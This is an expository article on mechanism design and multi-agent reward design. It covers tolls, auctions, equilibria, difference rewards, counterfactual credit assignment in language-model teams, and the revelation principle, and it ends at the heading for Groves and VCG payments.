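# Mechanism design when the designer cannot set the agents' rewards

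## What changes when a designer cannot set the agents' rewards?

Mechanism design studies how to choose the rules of an interaction so that participants who each pursue their own ends still produce a good collective result. The designer sets the rules but does not choose what the participants want. The field began in economics, where auctions are its best-known application. Computer scientists took it up in the 1990s, when they began writing protocols for machines belonging to many different owners.

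Some designers can set the agents' rewards. A team programming thirty warehouse robots, for example, writes the score that each robot tries to raise, and can edit that score if the robots crowd into one aisle. A city that sets tolls did not choose what drivers want, and it does not know where each driver is going or how much saving ten minutes is worth to them. If drivers crowd onto one bridge, the city can raise the toll there and see who goes elsewhere.

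Tolls change drivers' behaviour. New York charges a base toll of $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at peak hours. In the first year, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, an average fall of 11 per cent, according to figures from the MTA, which runs the programme (amNewYork, *Congestion pricing*, 2026). But the city can't tell from these figures whether $9 is the right toll, because they don't measure what the missing trips were worth to the people who gave them up.

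### Unknown rewards and uncontrolled rewards

The city does not know the drivers' rewards, and it could not change them if it did. A designer may have either of these problems without the other.

In road pricing, the main obstacle is the planner's lack of information. As *Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (2022) explains, there are tolls that lead drivers to choose routes that together minimise the total cost of travel. These tolls leave the drivers' preferences unchanged. A planner who knew every driver's value of time, starting point and destination could compute them by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Planners generally lack this information, which also changes over time.

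The table sets out the four combinations, with an example and a fitting tool for each.

| | The designer can set the rewards | The designer cannot set the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **The designer knows the rewards** | Robots that one team programs. Tool: reward design | Power stations whose running costs are on public record. Tool: added payments |
| **The designer does not know the rewards** | Second-hand robots whose old reward code nobody can read but the team may overwrite. Tool: reward design, or learning from behaviour if the old reward is worth keeping | Bidders in an auction, drivers on a toll road. Tool: mechanisms that elicit reports, or learning from behaviour where reports are impractical |

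A regulator who can see the power stations' costs can work out, without asking anyone, what subsidy would make the cleaner plant more profitable to run.

Auctions are harder because only the bidders know what the item is worth to them. Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, gives the example of users competing for disk space on a data server in Times Square. If the operator allocates the space based on how much each user says it is worth to them, users will exaggerate. The operator needs rules, usually with payments, that give users a reason to report honestly.

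Asking agents for their preferences may also be impractical or insufficient. *Online Learning for Traffic Routing* raises both problems for drivers and proposes instead to adjust tolls over time using the total flow on each road, which sensors already record. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) treats a related problem, in which an interested party cannot design an agent but can make limited changes to its surroundings, as when a teacher hands out gold stars. After each change, the interested party observes the agent's response and discards any guesses about its preferences that the response contradicts. Unlike in mechanism design, where agents report their preferences and the centre decides, the agents here take the final actions themselves and never report.

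The table includes the second-hand robots to show that a team that can set rewards does not need to know the existing ones, because it can delete the old reward and write another. Knowing the agents' rewards does not let a designer change them, but a designer who knows them can often use payments to get the same result. Even a team with full control over the rewards will not know which one to write if the robots serve customers and the team does not know what those customers want.

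### Terms and symbols

An *agent* is anything, such as a driver, a firm or a program, that chooses its actions to raise some quantity of its own, called its *reward*. Economists call the same quantity utility, and game theorists often call it payoff. An *outcome* is whatever the rules decide, such as who wins an auction. An agent's *type* is its private information, which determines its reward for every outcome. A driver's type might be a destination and a value for each minute saved. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns what the agents report or do into an outcome and, where the setting allows, into payments to or from agents, called *transfers*. The *system objective* is the quantity the designer wants to be high.

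In symbols, number the agents i = 1, …, n, and write θᵢ for the type of agent i and o for an outcome. When the agents take actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where an action may be no more than a reported type, the mechanism selects an outcome o(a) and a transfer tᵢ(a) for each agent. The reward of agent i is

uᵢ = vᵢ(θᵢ, o(a)) + tᵢ(a).

The valuation vᵢ is the outcome's worth to agent i in money, and a $9 toll is a transfer of tᵢ = −9. The system objective is a function G(θ, o) of all the types and the outcome. A benevolent designer might choose G = Σᵢ vᵢ(θᵢ, o), which leaves out transfers because the money a driver pays goes to the city and is not lost. Sandholm's *Automated Mechanism Design* (2003) also allows for a self-interested designer, who has a preference g(o) over outcomes and keeps the money, so that G = g(o) − Σᵢ tᵢ.

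Economists call a reward of this form quasilinear. According to Sandholm, it requires that the agent's valuation not depend on money, that the agent not care what others pay, and that the agent be risk-neutral. Conitzer and Sandholm call the assumption "quite unrealistic" in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002). For example, a $9 toll is a larger sacrifice for some drivers than for others.

The valuation function in the formula is known to everybody, but the type is secret. Sandholm explains that everyone knows the list of possible reward functions, and the type determines which one an agent has. The city knows what hurried and leisurely drivers want, but it does not know which kind a particular driver is. It may have a *prior*, a probability distribution from which it believes the types are drawn.

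Designers usually want a mechanism to be *individually rational*, meaning no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. They also usually want it to be *incentive-compatible*, or truthful, meaning no agent gains by misreporting its type. Whether misreporting benefits an agent can depend on what the others do, so the definition of truthfulness must also specify how the agents will play.

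### Best responses and equilibria

Two drivers each choose between a bridge and a ring road. Driver 2 has a van full of perishable goods and gains a great deal from an empty bridge. Each cell gives driver 1's reward and then driver 2's.

| | Driver 2: bridge | Driver 2: ring road |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: bridge** | 4, 1 | 6, 3 |
| **Driver 1: ring road** | 2, 10 | 1, 2 |

A *best response* is an action that earns an agent the highest reward, given what the others do. If driver 1 takes the bridge, driver 2's best response is the ring road (3 rather than 1). If driver 1 takes the ring road, driver 2's best response is the bridge (10 rather than 2). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) equates best response with greedy policy improvement, a term from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards by trial and error.

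Driver 1 does better by taking the bridge whether driver 2 takes it (4 rather than 2) or not (6 rather than 1). The bridge is therefore a *dominant strategy* for driver 1, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. Driver 2 has no dominant strategy but can predict that driver 1 will take the bridge, so driver 2 chooses the ring road. The result is the table's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest.

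Suppose driver 1 comes in two types. A hurried driver 1 has the rewards above, and a leisurely one prefers the ring road whatever driver 2 does. Driver 2 cannot tell them apart and believes that driver 1 is hurried with probability p. Driver 2's expected reward is p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 9p on the bridge and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p on the ring road. The ring road is therefore better when p is above 0.8. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, each agent has a plan for every type it might be, and each plan maximises that agent's expected reward given the other agents' plans and its beliefs about their types. With p = 0.9, driver 1 takes the bridge if hurried and the ring road if leisurely, while driver 2 takes the ring road.

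Driver 2 will regret this one time in ten, earning 2 when the bridge would have earned 10. Parkes also defines a stricter concept that rules out such regret. In an *ex post Nash equilibrium*, each agent's strategy must remain best whatever the others' types turn out to be, as long as the others play their equilibrium strategies.

These concepts differ in how much the agents have to know. An agent with a dominant strategy needs no beliefs about the other agents. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that truth-telling is then still optimal when other agents report falsely, for instance because they are irrational. They say Bayesian Nash equilibrium lacks this robustness, but a designer who uses it can often reach a higher value of the system objective.

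The two drivers also show why a toll-setter needs to know their rewards. Suppose driver 1 is hurried. Without a toll, the drivers reach a total of 6 + 3 = 9. The best total is 12, with driver 2's van alone on the bridge. A bridge toll of 6 achieves this without changing what either driver wants. Driver 1 now prefers the ring road whether driver 2 takes the bridge (2 rather than −2) or the ring road (1 rather than 0), and driver 2 still prefers paying for an empty bridge (4 rather than 2). But suppose the city misjudged the van, and an empty bridge is worth only 5 to driver 2. Then neither driver will pay the toll, and both take the ring road for a total of 3. Without the toll they would have had 9, the best total possible in that case.

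A city can sometimes avoid having to guess the price. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a tax on harm, which requires a central authority to know the cost of the harm fairly accurately, with cap-and-trade, where the authority issues a fixed number of permits and lets the agents trade them. Suppose the city issues one bridge permit. Driver 1 would pay up to 4 to hold it rather than see driver 2 hold it. Driver 2 would pay up to 7 if the empty bridge is worth 10 to the van, and up to 2 if it is worth 5. Trade correctly gives the permit to driver 2 in the first case and driver 1 in the second, without the city learning these figures. But the city must still know that one permit is the right number, and the argument assumes that trading costs nothing, which is a strong assumption when the drivers are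 strangers and each has a reason to bluff.

### Where the theory came from, and a confusion of names

Economists had worked out the central truthful payment rules by 1973. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001), first presented in 1999, applied them to a problem in computing. Computers on the Internet belong to different people and will probably do what benefits their owners, but protocol designers had assumed that computers would follow instructions. Nisan and Ronen therefore added payments to the algorithm and asked what the combination could achieve.

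In Nisan and Ronen's main example, tasks must be divided among n machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible, but only each machine knows how long each task would take it. One truthful mechanism gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it. This mechanism runs quickly, but its schedule can take up to n times as long as the best one. Nisan and Ronen also proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a schedule less than twice as long as the best one.

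Conitzer and Sandholm proposed in 2002 that a computer design the mechanism for each case, given the possible outcomes, the agents, their possible types with the probability of each, and an objective. They called this automated mechanism design. It shares the abbreviation AMD with Nisan and Ronen's algorithmic mechanism design, in which a person designs a mechanism that a computer is meant to run in reasonable time. Sandholm wrote in a 2003 footnote that the two are "completely different". That is a little strong, since both use the same notions of type, mechanism and truthfulness, but a mechanism that took a week of computing to find may run almost instantly, and one that was quick to find can be slow to run.

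In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, considered large systems of learning programs with a given system objective, which they called world utility. They asked which reward functions would make that objective high if the individual programs pursued them successfully. Their early test problems included routing data packets through a network. This approach is called the theory of collectives, and the thirty robots are an example of it.

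Parkes compared the theory of collectives with mechanism design in 2004. In the formula given earlier, the designer of a collective writes uᵢ directly. A mechanism designer must take the valuation and the type as given, and can influence uᵢ only through the outcome and the transfer. Parkes adds that the theory of collectives assumes a centre with enough information to compute the system objective, and that it allows for agents of limited rationality who adjust their behaviour over many rounds, whereas mechanism design has traditionally dealt with one-off settings and agents who play the equilibrium. He remarks that the robotics team's problem would look trivial to a mechanism designer, because a team that can set every reward and faces no private information has no incentives left to correct. The remaining difficulty is learning. If the team sets every robot's reward equal to the system objective,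 the robots' interests coincide, but each robot will still struggle to tell what its own action contributed to a score that twenty-nine others are changing at the same time.

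## If the designer could set the rewards, what would make them good?

Rewarding all thirty warehouse robots with the system objective, G, gives them a common goal but makes it hard for each robot to learn which of its own actions helped. Each robot needs a reward that encourages actions that raise G and that it can learn to increase.

In this literature, a learnable reward is one that an agent can easily learn to maximise. The term does not refer to a reward function fitted to data, such as a model of human ratings.

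### Measuring alignment and learnability

A designer with full control faces no private types, so G depends only on what the agents do. The agents' joint state, z, is everything about their positions and actions that affects G. Agent i's part of z is zᵢ, and everyone else's is z₋ᵢ. The designer writes a reward gᵢ(z) for each agent i.

A reward is *factored* if, whenever agent i alone changes what it does, gᵢ rises exactly when G rises. Agogino and Tumer (2008), in *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Domains*, measure how close a reward comes to this. Their degree of factoredness is

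Fᵢ = Σ_z Σ_z′ u[(gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′)) × (G(z) − G(z′))] / Σ_z Σ_z′ 1,

where z and z′ differ only in agent i's part, and u[x] is 1 for positive x and 0 for negative x. The denominator counts the pairs of states. Fᵢ is therefore the share of agent i's possible changes that move its reward and G in the same direction, and a factored reward scores 1.

*Learnability* compares the agent's influence on its own reward with everyone else's:

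Lᵢ(z, z′) = |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z₋ᵢ, z′ᵢ)| / |gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′₋ᵢ, zᵢ)|.

In the numerator, agent i switches to its part of z′ while the others stay as they were. In the denominator, the others switch and agent i stays as it was. Averaging the ratio over many alternatives z′ gives the learnability of the reward at z. It works like a signal-to-noise ratio, with the other agents as the noise. Neither measure depends on the learning algorithm, so a designer can compare candidate rewards before training any agents.

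A reward can easily have one property without the other. A robot rewarded for the distance it drives will learn quickly but may achieve nothing useful. If the robot's reward is G, the reward is factored, but the robot learns slowly.

### Subtracting what the agent cannot affect

The standard way to get both is to start from G and subtract something that agent i has no influence over:

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − Γ(z₋ᵢ).

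Γ can be any function of the other agents' states. To see that the reward is factored, let agent i move from z to z′ while z₋ᵢ stays the same. Then

gᵢ(z) − gᵢ(z′) = [G(z) − Γ(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z′) − Γ(z₋ᵢ)]
= G(z) − G(z′).

The agent's reward changes by exactly as much as G does. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* gives the widest class of factored rewards, which includes any function of G and z₋ᵢ that increases with G. For instance, doubling a robot's reward leaves it factored.

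Subtraction helps with learning because it doesn't change the agent's own effect on the reward. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, which applies these rewards to circuit design, explains that the learnability ratio has the same numerator for both rewards but usually a much smaller denominator after the subtraction.

Suppose 100 agents each choose 0 or 1, and G is the sum of their choices. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises G by 1. If the other 99 choose at random, their total has a standard deviation of √(99 × ¼), or about 5. An agent whose reward is G has to detect an effect of 1 in noise of about 5. It would need about 400 rounds, half with each choice, before the expected gap between its average rewards for the two choices was twice the standard error. This assumes the others keep choosing at random instead of learning too. Subtracting the other agents'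 total from G removes the noise and leaves only the agent's own choice, so one try of each action is enough.

This case is unusually easy because the contributions are additive. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that when contributions interact, a collective cannot in general have rewards that are both factored and entirely free of the other agents' influence.

### Team, local and difference rewards

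Designers mostly choose among three kinds of reward. A *team reward* gives every agent G. A *local reward* depends only on what the agent itself achieves, not on its effect on others. A *difference reward* is G minus the value G would have if the agent were removed or replaced by a fixed stand-in.

Two rovers each visit one of two sites. Observing site A is worth 10 and site B is worth 6, but a second observation of the same site adds nothing. A rover's local reward is the value of the site it visits. Its difference reward is G minus what the other rover would have achieved alone.

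| Rover 1, rover 2 | G, paid to both as a team reward | Local rewards | Difference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| A, B | 16 | 10, 6 | 10, 6 |
| B, A | 16 | 6, 10 | 6, 10 |
| B, B | 6 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |

With local rewards, going to A is a dominant strategy for both rovers, and G is 10. With difference rewards, a rover that finds the other at A earns 0 by joining it and 6 by going to B, so the stable arrangements have one rover at each site, and G is 16. The local reward is perfectly learnable, since the other rover has no effect on it, but its degree of factoredness is ½, because moving from B to A always raises a rover's local reward but raises G only if the other rover is at B.

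The team reward would also separate these two rovers. With so few agents, the difference reward has no advantage in learnability either. When rover 1 visits A, its difference reward varies between 0 and 10 depending on rover 2, and its team reward varies between 10 and 16. When it visits B, the difference reward varies between 0 and 6, and the team reward between 6 and 16. The difference reward gains an advantage when another 98 rovers are working at distant sites, because their successes and failures all affect the team reward but cancel out of rover 1's difference reward.

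A simulated bar shows how far local and difference rewards can diverge in a crowd. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer had 168 agents each choose one night of the week to attend. In one version, a night with y people produced total enjoyment of y × e^(−y/6), which is highest when six people come. The local reward gave each agent an equal share of its night's enjoyment. That share is always larger on an emptier night, so the agents have reason to spread out evenly, 24 to a night, for a weekly total of about 3.1. The best possible total is about 13.2, with six people on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

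Difference rewards make this odd arrangement stable and push agents away from the even spread. An agent on a night with 24 people lowers that night's enjoyment by 0.058, but if it moved to another night, bringing attendance there to 25, it would lower enjoyment there by only 0.052. So its reward rises if it moves to the larger crowd. Few human drinkers would make that sacrifice unless someone paid them, but Wolpert and colleagues could write it into the agents' rewards. In their simulations, the difference reward gave the best results, followed by the team reward and then the equal share.

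Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same order in a similar problem, in which 100 agents chose among five stretches of beach that each suited seven people. The local reward here was the total enjoyment on the agent's own stretch. They averaged the results over 30 runs.

Factored rewards do not solve every coordination problem, because the definition only covers one agent changing its action at a time. If both rovers are at A and each would get a reward of 6 by moving to B alone, both may switch at once, and G drops from 10 to 6. They have to take turns, or explore at random until they happen to separate.

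A factored system can also settle on a poor outcome that no agent can improve alone. Suppose two rovers can each earn 5 at their own small sites or together lift a rock worth 20. If both are at their small sites, G is 10. A rover that goes to the rock alone lifts nothing and its difference reward falls from 5 to 0, so neither goes. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses such tasks by splitting the total reward into parts that only a group of k agents can earn together. It then assigns credit at several values of k, so that the credit reflects the contributions of groups as well as individuals.

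### Choosing a stand-in

To compute the subtracted term, researchers fix the missing agent's state at some chosen value and recompute G, which they call *clamping*. Wolpert and his co-authors named the resulting reward the *wonderful life utility*, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. The name fits best when the chosen value represents the agent's absence. The reward then resembles the payments in Groves mechanisms, a family of truthful mechanisms.

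The stand-in need not be an action the agent could actually take. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) also clamps an agent to its average action. If an agent has three equally likely moves, its average action is a third of each. The agent could never do this, but the reward can still be computed if G has a value there. The reward is factored for any fixed stand-in because the subtracted term depends only on the other agents, so the choice of stand-in affects only learnability.

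The *aristocrat utility* goes a step further. It subtracts the average value of G over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely the agent was to take each:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − E[G | z₋ᵢ].

Suppose rover 2 is at A and rover 1 is equally likely to choose either site. The average of G is (10 + 16)/2 = 13, so rover 1 earns −3 at A and 3 at B. If the stand-in were an absent rover, rover 1 would earn 0 at A and 6 at B. B is better by 6 either way, but the aristocrat utility is centred on zero, so its sign shows whether an action was better or worse than the rover's usual behaviour.

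Under some approximations, the aristocrat utility has the highest learnability of any reward of the form G(z) − Γ(z₋ᵢ), but it is awkward to use. The agent needs the current probabilities of its own actions to compute it, and those probabilities change once the agent starts pursuing the new reward. The calculation also grows quickly, and Tumer and Agogino point out that an agent with four actions and ten time steps has 4¹⁰ possible action sequences, over a million. So they averaged over only the latest step and treated its four actions as equally likely. This simplified reward did no better than one that removes the agent, and much worse than one that clamps it to its average action.

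Wolpert and Tumer compared stand-ins for an agent's action in a bar problem with 60 agents, who each attended between one and six nights a week, depending on the version. Clamping to the average action worked well in every version. Clamping to attendance every night worked badly when agents attended only one or two nights, but about as well as the average action at six nights, where the two stand-ins are nearly the same. Removing the agent worked almost as well as clamping to the average action, though its performance fell slightly as the number of nights grew. Performance under the team reward fell much more.

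Removing the agent has a practical advantage that partly makes up for this. When each agent attends one night, it needs to know only how many people came that night, because the terms for the other nights cancel. If the agent is replaced by the average action instead, it needs to know the attendance on all seven nights.

### The rover experiments

Tumer and Agogino (2002) tested these rewards on simulated rovers collecting tokens from a grid, where each token counts only once per episode. In the hardest layout, the valuable tokens lay in one corner. Forty rovers on a 20 × 20 grid had 20 steps per episode. Rovers with a local reward all headed for that corner and collected less than rovers moving at random. Rovers with the team reward did slightly better but learned slowly. The simplified aristocrat utility and the reward computed by removing the agent both did very well, and the reward computed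 by clamping to the average action came close to the best possible result. As Tumer and Agogino raised the number of rovers from 10 to 100, enlarging the grid to match, performance fell rapidly with the team reward but not with the difference rewards.

Rovers with the local reward did much better when the token values rose gradually towards the corner, because they picked up useful tokens on the way. In the time available, rovers with the team reward still failed to learn even which direction to go.

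Learning could also make performance worse. In the corner layout, Tumer and Agogino saw performance drop at first under both the local and the team reward, as the rovers learned the wrong actions. It later recovered under the team reward but never under the local one. A local reward gives a rover credit for reaching valuable tokens that another rover would have collected anyway, so as rovers become more skilled, they can spend more effort on the same few tokens.

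A real rover might not know where all the others are. If it computes its difference reward from only the rovers it can see, it will sometimes get credit for a token that an unseen rover would have collected, so the reward is no longer fully factored. But the unseen rovers also no longer affect the reward, which may make learning easier. When agents have little time to learn, a slightly misaligned reward could therefore serve the designer better than a perfectly aligned one.

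Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) argue in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* that the best rewards depend on how the agents plan and learn as well as on the task. They criticise the theory of collectives for ignoring this. In their experiments, two agents with little computing time per decision each adjusted their own reward by trial and error, judging the changes by the team's results. In both of the simple tasks tested, the pair did better than agents that used the team reward and spent all their computing time on planning. Separate rewards also helped the agents to specialise. However, such rewards suit particular agents, so a designer might need different ones for a faster planner.

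### When agents react to each other

The proof that difference rewards are factored assumes that the other agents' states stay the same when agent i changes. This is true if all the agents act at once. But if rover 2 follows rover 1's tracks, rover 1's choice changes rover 2's position, and the subtracted term changes with it. Wolpert and colleagues give their guarantee only for groups of agents that do not affect one another's later states. Clamping is still easy to compute when this condition fails, because the designer just takes the record of what happened, changes one agent's entries and recalculates G, without guessing how events would have unfolded. But the result may no longer measure what the agent contributed.

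The problem is acute in teams of language models, where one model usually reads what another has written. Training for these teams often starts from a single score for the final answer, which has revived interest in difference rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), one such system, Kimi's Agent Swarm, produces runs of up to 1,500 coordinated steps. If every step receives the same credit, a message that decided the outcome is rewarded no more than a routine one.

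In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train pairs in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. To find the Thinker's contribution, they have the Solver answer again without the reasoning and subtract the second score from the first. A Thinker whose Solver would have succeeded anyway receives no reward. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward instead combines the scores from both runs.

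The second run does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its score does not bias the training. Li and colleagues prove this, and also show that the subtraction reduces noise only if the second score predicts the first well enough. In their main comparison, the difference reward beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 combinations of model and test, including all four on MATH500, the test closest to the training problems, where the gains were between 1 and 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, however, one model scored 45 per cent with the difference reward and 57.5 per cent with the shared one. The comparison also did not hold computation equal, because the difference reward used extra scoring runs.

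Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, but Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, argue that training needs the value of one message compared with others the agent might have written. They return to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitute an alternative, and let the rest of the team continue to the end. Each alternative's credit is its average score minus the average for the other alternatives. Measuring credit by removing the agent instead would shift every alternative's credit by the same amount. This would preserve their ranking but could make comparisons between different agents or moments misleading.

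Rerunning the team gave much better estimates than prediction. Using four continuations per message, Chen and colleagues ranked the alternatives with a correlation of 0.69 to a ranking from 16 continuations. Two separate rankings from 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A *critic*, a model trained on the same runs to predict the final score, reached 0.29. A two-agent team trained with the credits from the reruns scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than a team trained by the stronger of two existing methods.

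The method requires a complete record of everything that could affect the rest of the run. A team acting on a live website, for example, may be unable to restore the site to its earlier state. The number of runs needed also grows with the number of messages to assess. Eight runs divided among five messages allow fewer than two alternatives per message, which is too few to compare.

*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra scoring. It extends the aristocrat utility to agents that act in a fixed order. An agent's credit is the expected team reward given its action, minus the expected team reward just before it acted. The credit includes the effect of later agents' responses, which may differ for each action. To estimate the credit, *COSAC* fits a simple model in which every agent's action adds a separate amount to the team reward. It then samples how later agents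 would have responded and uses the model to value those responses.

This reduced regret during training (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) by 61 per cent on a Python coding task, compared with giving every agent the team reward. On science questions, it reduced regret by 17 per cent compared with the best competing method without a critic. The estimates are unbiased only if the fitted model is right. Agents' contributions are often not additive, as with the rovers' shared site, and Deshmukh and colleagues then have to add terms for pairs of agents.

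Chance also adds noise, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) uses the same random draws in the real run and the counterfactual one, so that a lucky later answer does not look like the result of an earlier choice.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives each agent a weighted sum of a shared reward for accuracy, a reward for its own contribution, and a reward for using tools correctly. The tool-use reward gives agents feedback even when the final answer is wrong. But it depends on the agent's own behaviour, so the proof of factoredness does not cover the sum. If the tool-use reward is weighted too heavily, an agent may gain by making correct tool calls that don't improve the answer.

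## How can rules and payments make agents reveal private rewards?

A seller wants an item to go to whichever of three bidders values it most. The bidders value it at 10, 7 and 3, and each knows only its own value. If the seller asks for their values and gives the item free to whoever names the highest, every bidder has an incentive to name a huge number, so the seller can't learn their true values from the answers.

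Charging the winner its own bid creates the opposite problem. A bidder with a value of 10 gains nothing by winning with a bid of 10, so it will bid less. How much less depends on what it expects the others to bid. If it bids 6 because it guesses that nobody else will go above 5, the bidder with a value of 7 can win with 6.50. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, explains both failures and then William Vickrey's 1961 solution, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

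Under Vickrey's rule, the bidder with a value of 10 wins, pays 7 and earns a reward of 3. The table shows what each bidder would get by changing its bid while the other two bid their true values.

| Value | Honest bid | Higher bid | Lower bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Wins, pays 7, reward 3 | Still wins and pays 7, reward 3 | Same result above 7; below 7 it loses, reward 0 |
| 7 | Loses, reward 0 | Above 10 it wins and pays 10, reward −3 | Still loses, reward 0 |
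| 3 | Loses, reward 0 | Above 10 it wins and pays 10, reward −7 | Still loses, reward 0 |

A bidder's bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. Let p be the highest of the other bids. Winning is worth the bidder's value minus p, and losing is worth 0, so the bidder wants to win when its value is above p and to lose when it is below. An honest bid gets the bidder the outcome it wants in both cases, whether or not the other bids are honest.

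The argument assumes that bidders act separately. If the bidder with a value of 7 agrees to bid only 3, the winner pays 3 instead of 7, and the two can share the 4 saved. Factored rewards have a similar limit.

### Truthful reports and willing participants

Vickrey's auction is *dominant-strategy incentive-compatible*, which means that an honest report is best for each agent whatever the others report. Write θ̂ᵢ for a type that agent i might report and θ̂₋ᵢ for the others' reports. The condition is that

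vᵢ(θᵢ, o(θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ)) + tᵢ(θᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(θᵢ, o(θ̂ᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ)) + tᵢ(θ̂ᵢ, θ̂₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every true type θᵢ, every false report θ̂ᵢ and every θ̂₋ᵢ. The left side is the agent's reward from honesty, and the right side is its reward from the false report.

A mechanism is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* if honesty is best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the other types and assuming that the other agents are honest:

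E[vᵢ(θᵢ, o(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) + tᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[vᵢ(θᵢ, o(θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ)) + tᵢ(θ̂ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ].

For example, suppose each bidder believes that the other two values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. The seller gives the item to the bidder who reports the highest value and charges that bidder two-thirds of the report. A bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability (r/12)² and then keeps v − 2r/3. Its expected reward is proportional to r²(v − 2r/3), which is highest at r = v, so it does best by reporting its true value. The bidder with a value of 10 reports 10 and pays 6.67. But the mechanism is truthful only in the Bayesian sense, because if that bidder found out that the other reports were 7 and 3, it would prefer to report just over 7 and pay about 4.67.

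Agents must also be willing to take part. Sandholm points out that a designer who ignored this could simply charge everyone an infinite amount. He measures each agent's reward against what it would get by staying out, which he sets at zero, and distinguishes three versions of individual rationality by what the agent knows when it decides:

- *Ex ante*: the agent expects to do at least as well by taking part before it knows even its own type.
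- *Ex interim*: it expects this once it knows its own type, whatever that type is.
- *Ex post*: it does at least as well for every combination of types, so it would take part even if it knew everyone's.

An entry fee shows how the three senses of individual rationality differ. In Vickrey's auction with the same beliefs, a bidder with value v expects a reward of v³/432, which averages 1 over all values. Suppose the seller charges each of the three bidders 0.50 to enter. A bidder who did not yet know its value would still expect to gain 0.50, so the auction is individually rational ex ante. It is not individually rational ex interim, because a bidder with a value below 6 expects a reward smaller than the fee. A bidder with a value of 9 expects 1.69 before the fee and will enter, but if it loses, it will be 0.50 worse off than if it had stayed out, so the auction is not individually rational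 ex post either. Without the fee, Vickrey's auction is individually rational in all three senses.

### The revelation principle

The designer could choose from endlessly many mechanisms, such as those with several rounds of bidding or secret offers. According to the *revelation principle*, whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, some truthful mechanism in which agents only report their types achieves too.

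The proof builds an interface that plays for the agents. Suppose that in the original mechanism's equilibrium, an agent of type θᵢ takes the action sᵢ(θᵢ). The interface asks each agent for its type, works out the corresponding action and plays it in the original mechanism. If all agents are honest, the outcome is

o*(θ) = o(s₁(θ₁), …, sₙ(θₙ)),

exactly as before, and the transfers are the same too. Suppose an agent could gain by reporting θ̂ᵢ to the interface. Then it could have gained in the original mechanism by playing sᵢ(θ̂ᵢ) instead of sᵢ(θᵢ), but sᵢ(θᵢ) was already its best choice. So honesty is best. The argument works for both dominant strategies and Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

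This construction produces the auction that charges the winner two-thirds of its report. In an ordinary auction where the winner pays its bid, three bidders with those beliefs are in equilibrium when each bids two-thirds of its value. The interface takes a bidder's honest value and bids two-thirds of it on the bidder's behalf.

This saves the designer a lot of searching. It also means that to prove no mechanism can achieve something, it is enough to prove that no truthful mechanism can. However, honesty may not be the new mechanism's only equilibrium, so agents might still settle on a worse one.

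The designer must also be able to commit to the rules. Parkes notes that if a seller cannot commit to a second-price auction, the auction starts to look like a first-price one. Once the bidder in the example reveals a value of 10, the seller would like to charge 9.99. A bidder who expects this will not reveal 10.

Parkes states the principle with the proviso "computational concerns aside". A truthful mechanism of this kind requires each agent to work out and report its complete type. In a rising-price auction, a bidder who knows only that its value is between 8 and 12 can keep bidding until the price reaches 8. If its last rival drops out at 7, it never has to work out its exact value.

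When computation is limited, a truthful mechanism can even be strictly worse than one that isn't truthful. In *Computational Criticisms of the Revelation Principle* (2004), Conitzer and Sandholm describe settings in which running the best truthful mechanism means solving an NP-complete problem, which no known algorithm always solves quickly. They construct a different mechanism that leaves the hard problem to one of the agents. The designer does as well as under the best truthful mechanism if the agent can solve the problem, and better if it can't, because the agent then fails to find the action that would be best for itself but worse for the designer. An interface that copied this failure would no longer be truthful, since the agent could gain by reporting something else.

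### Groves and VCG payments

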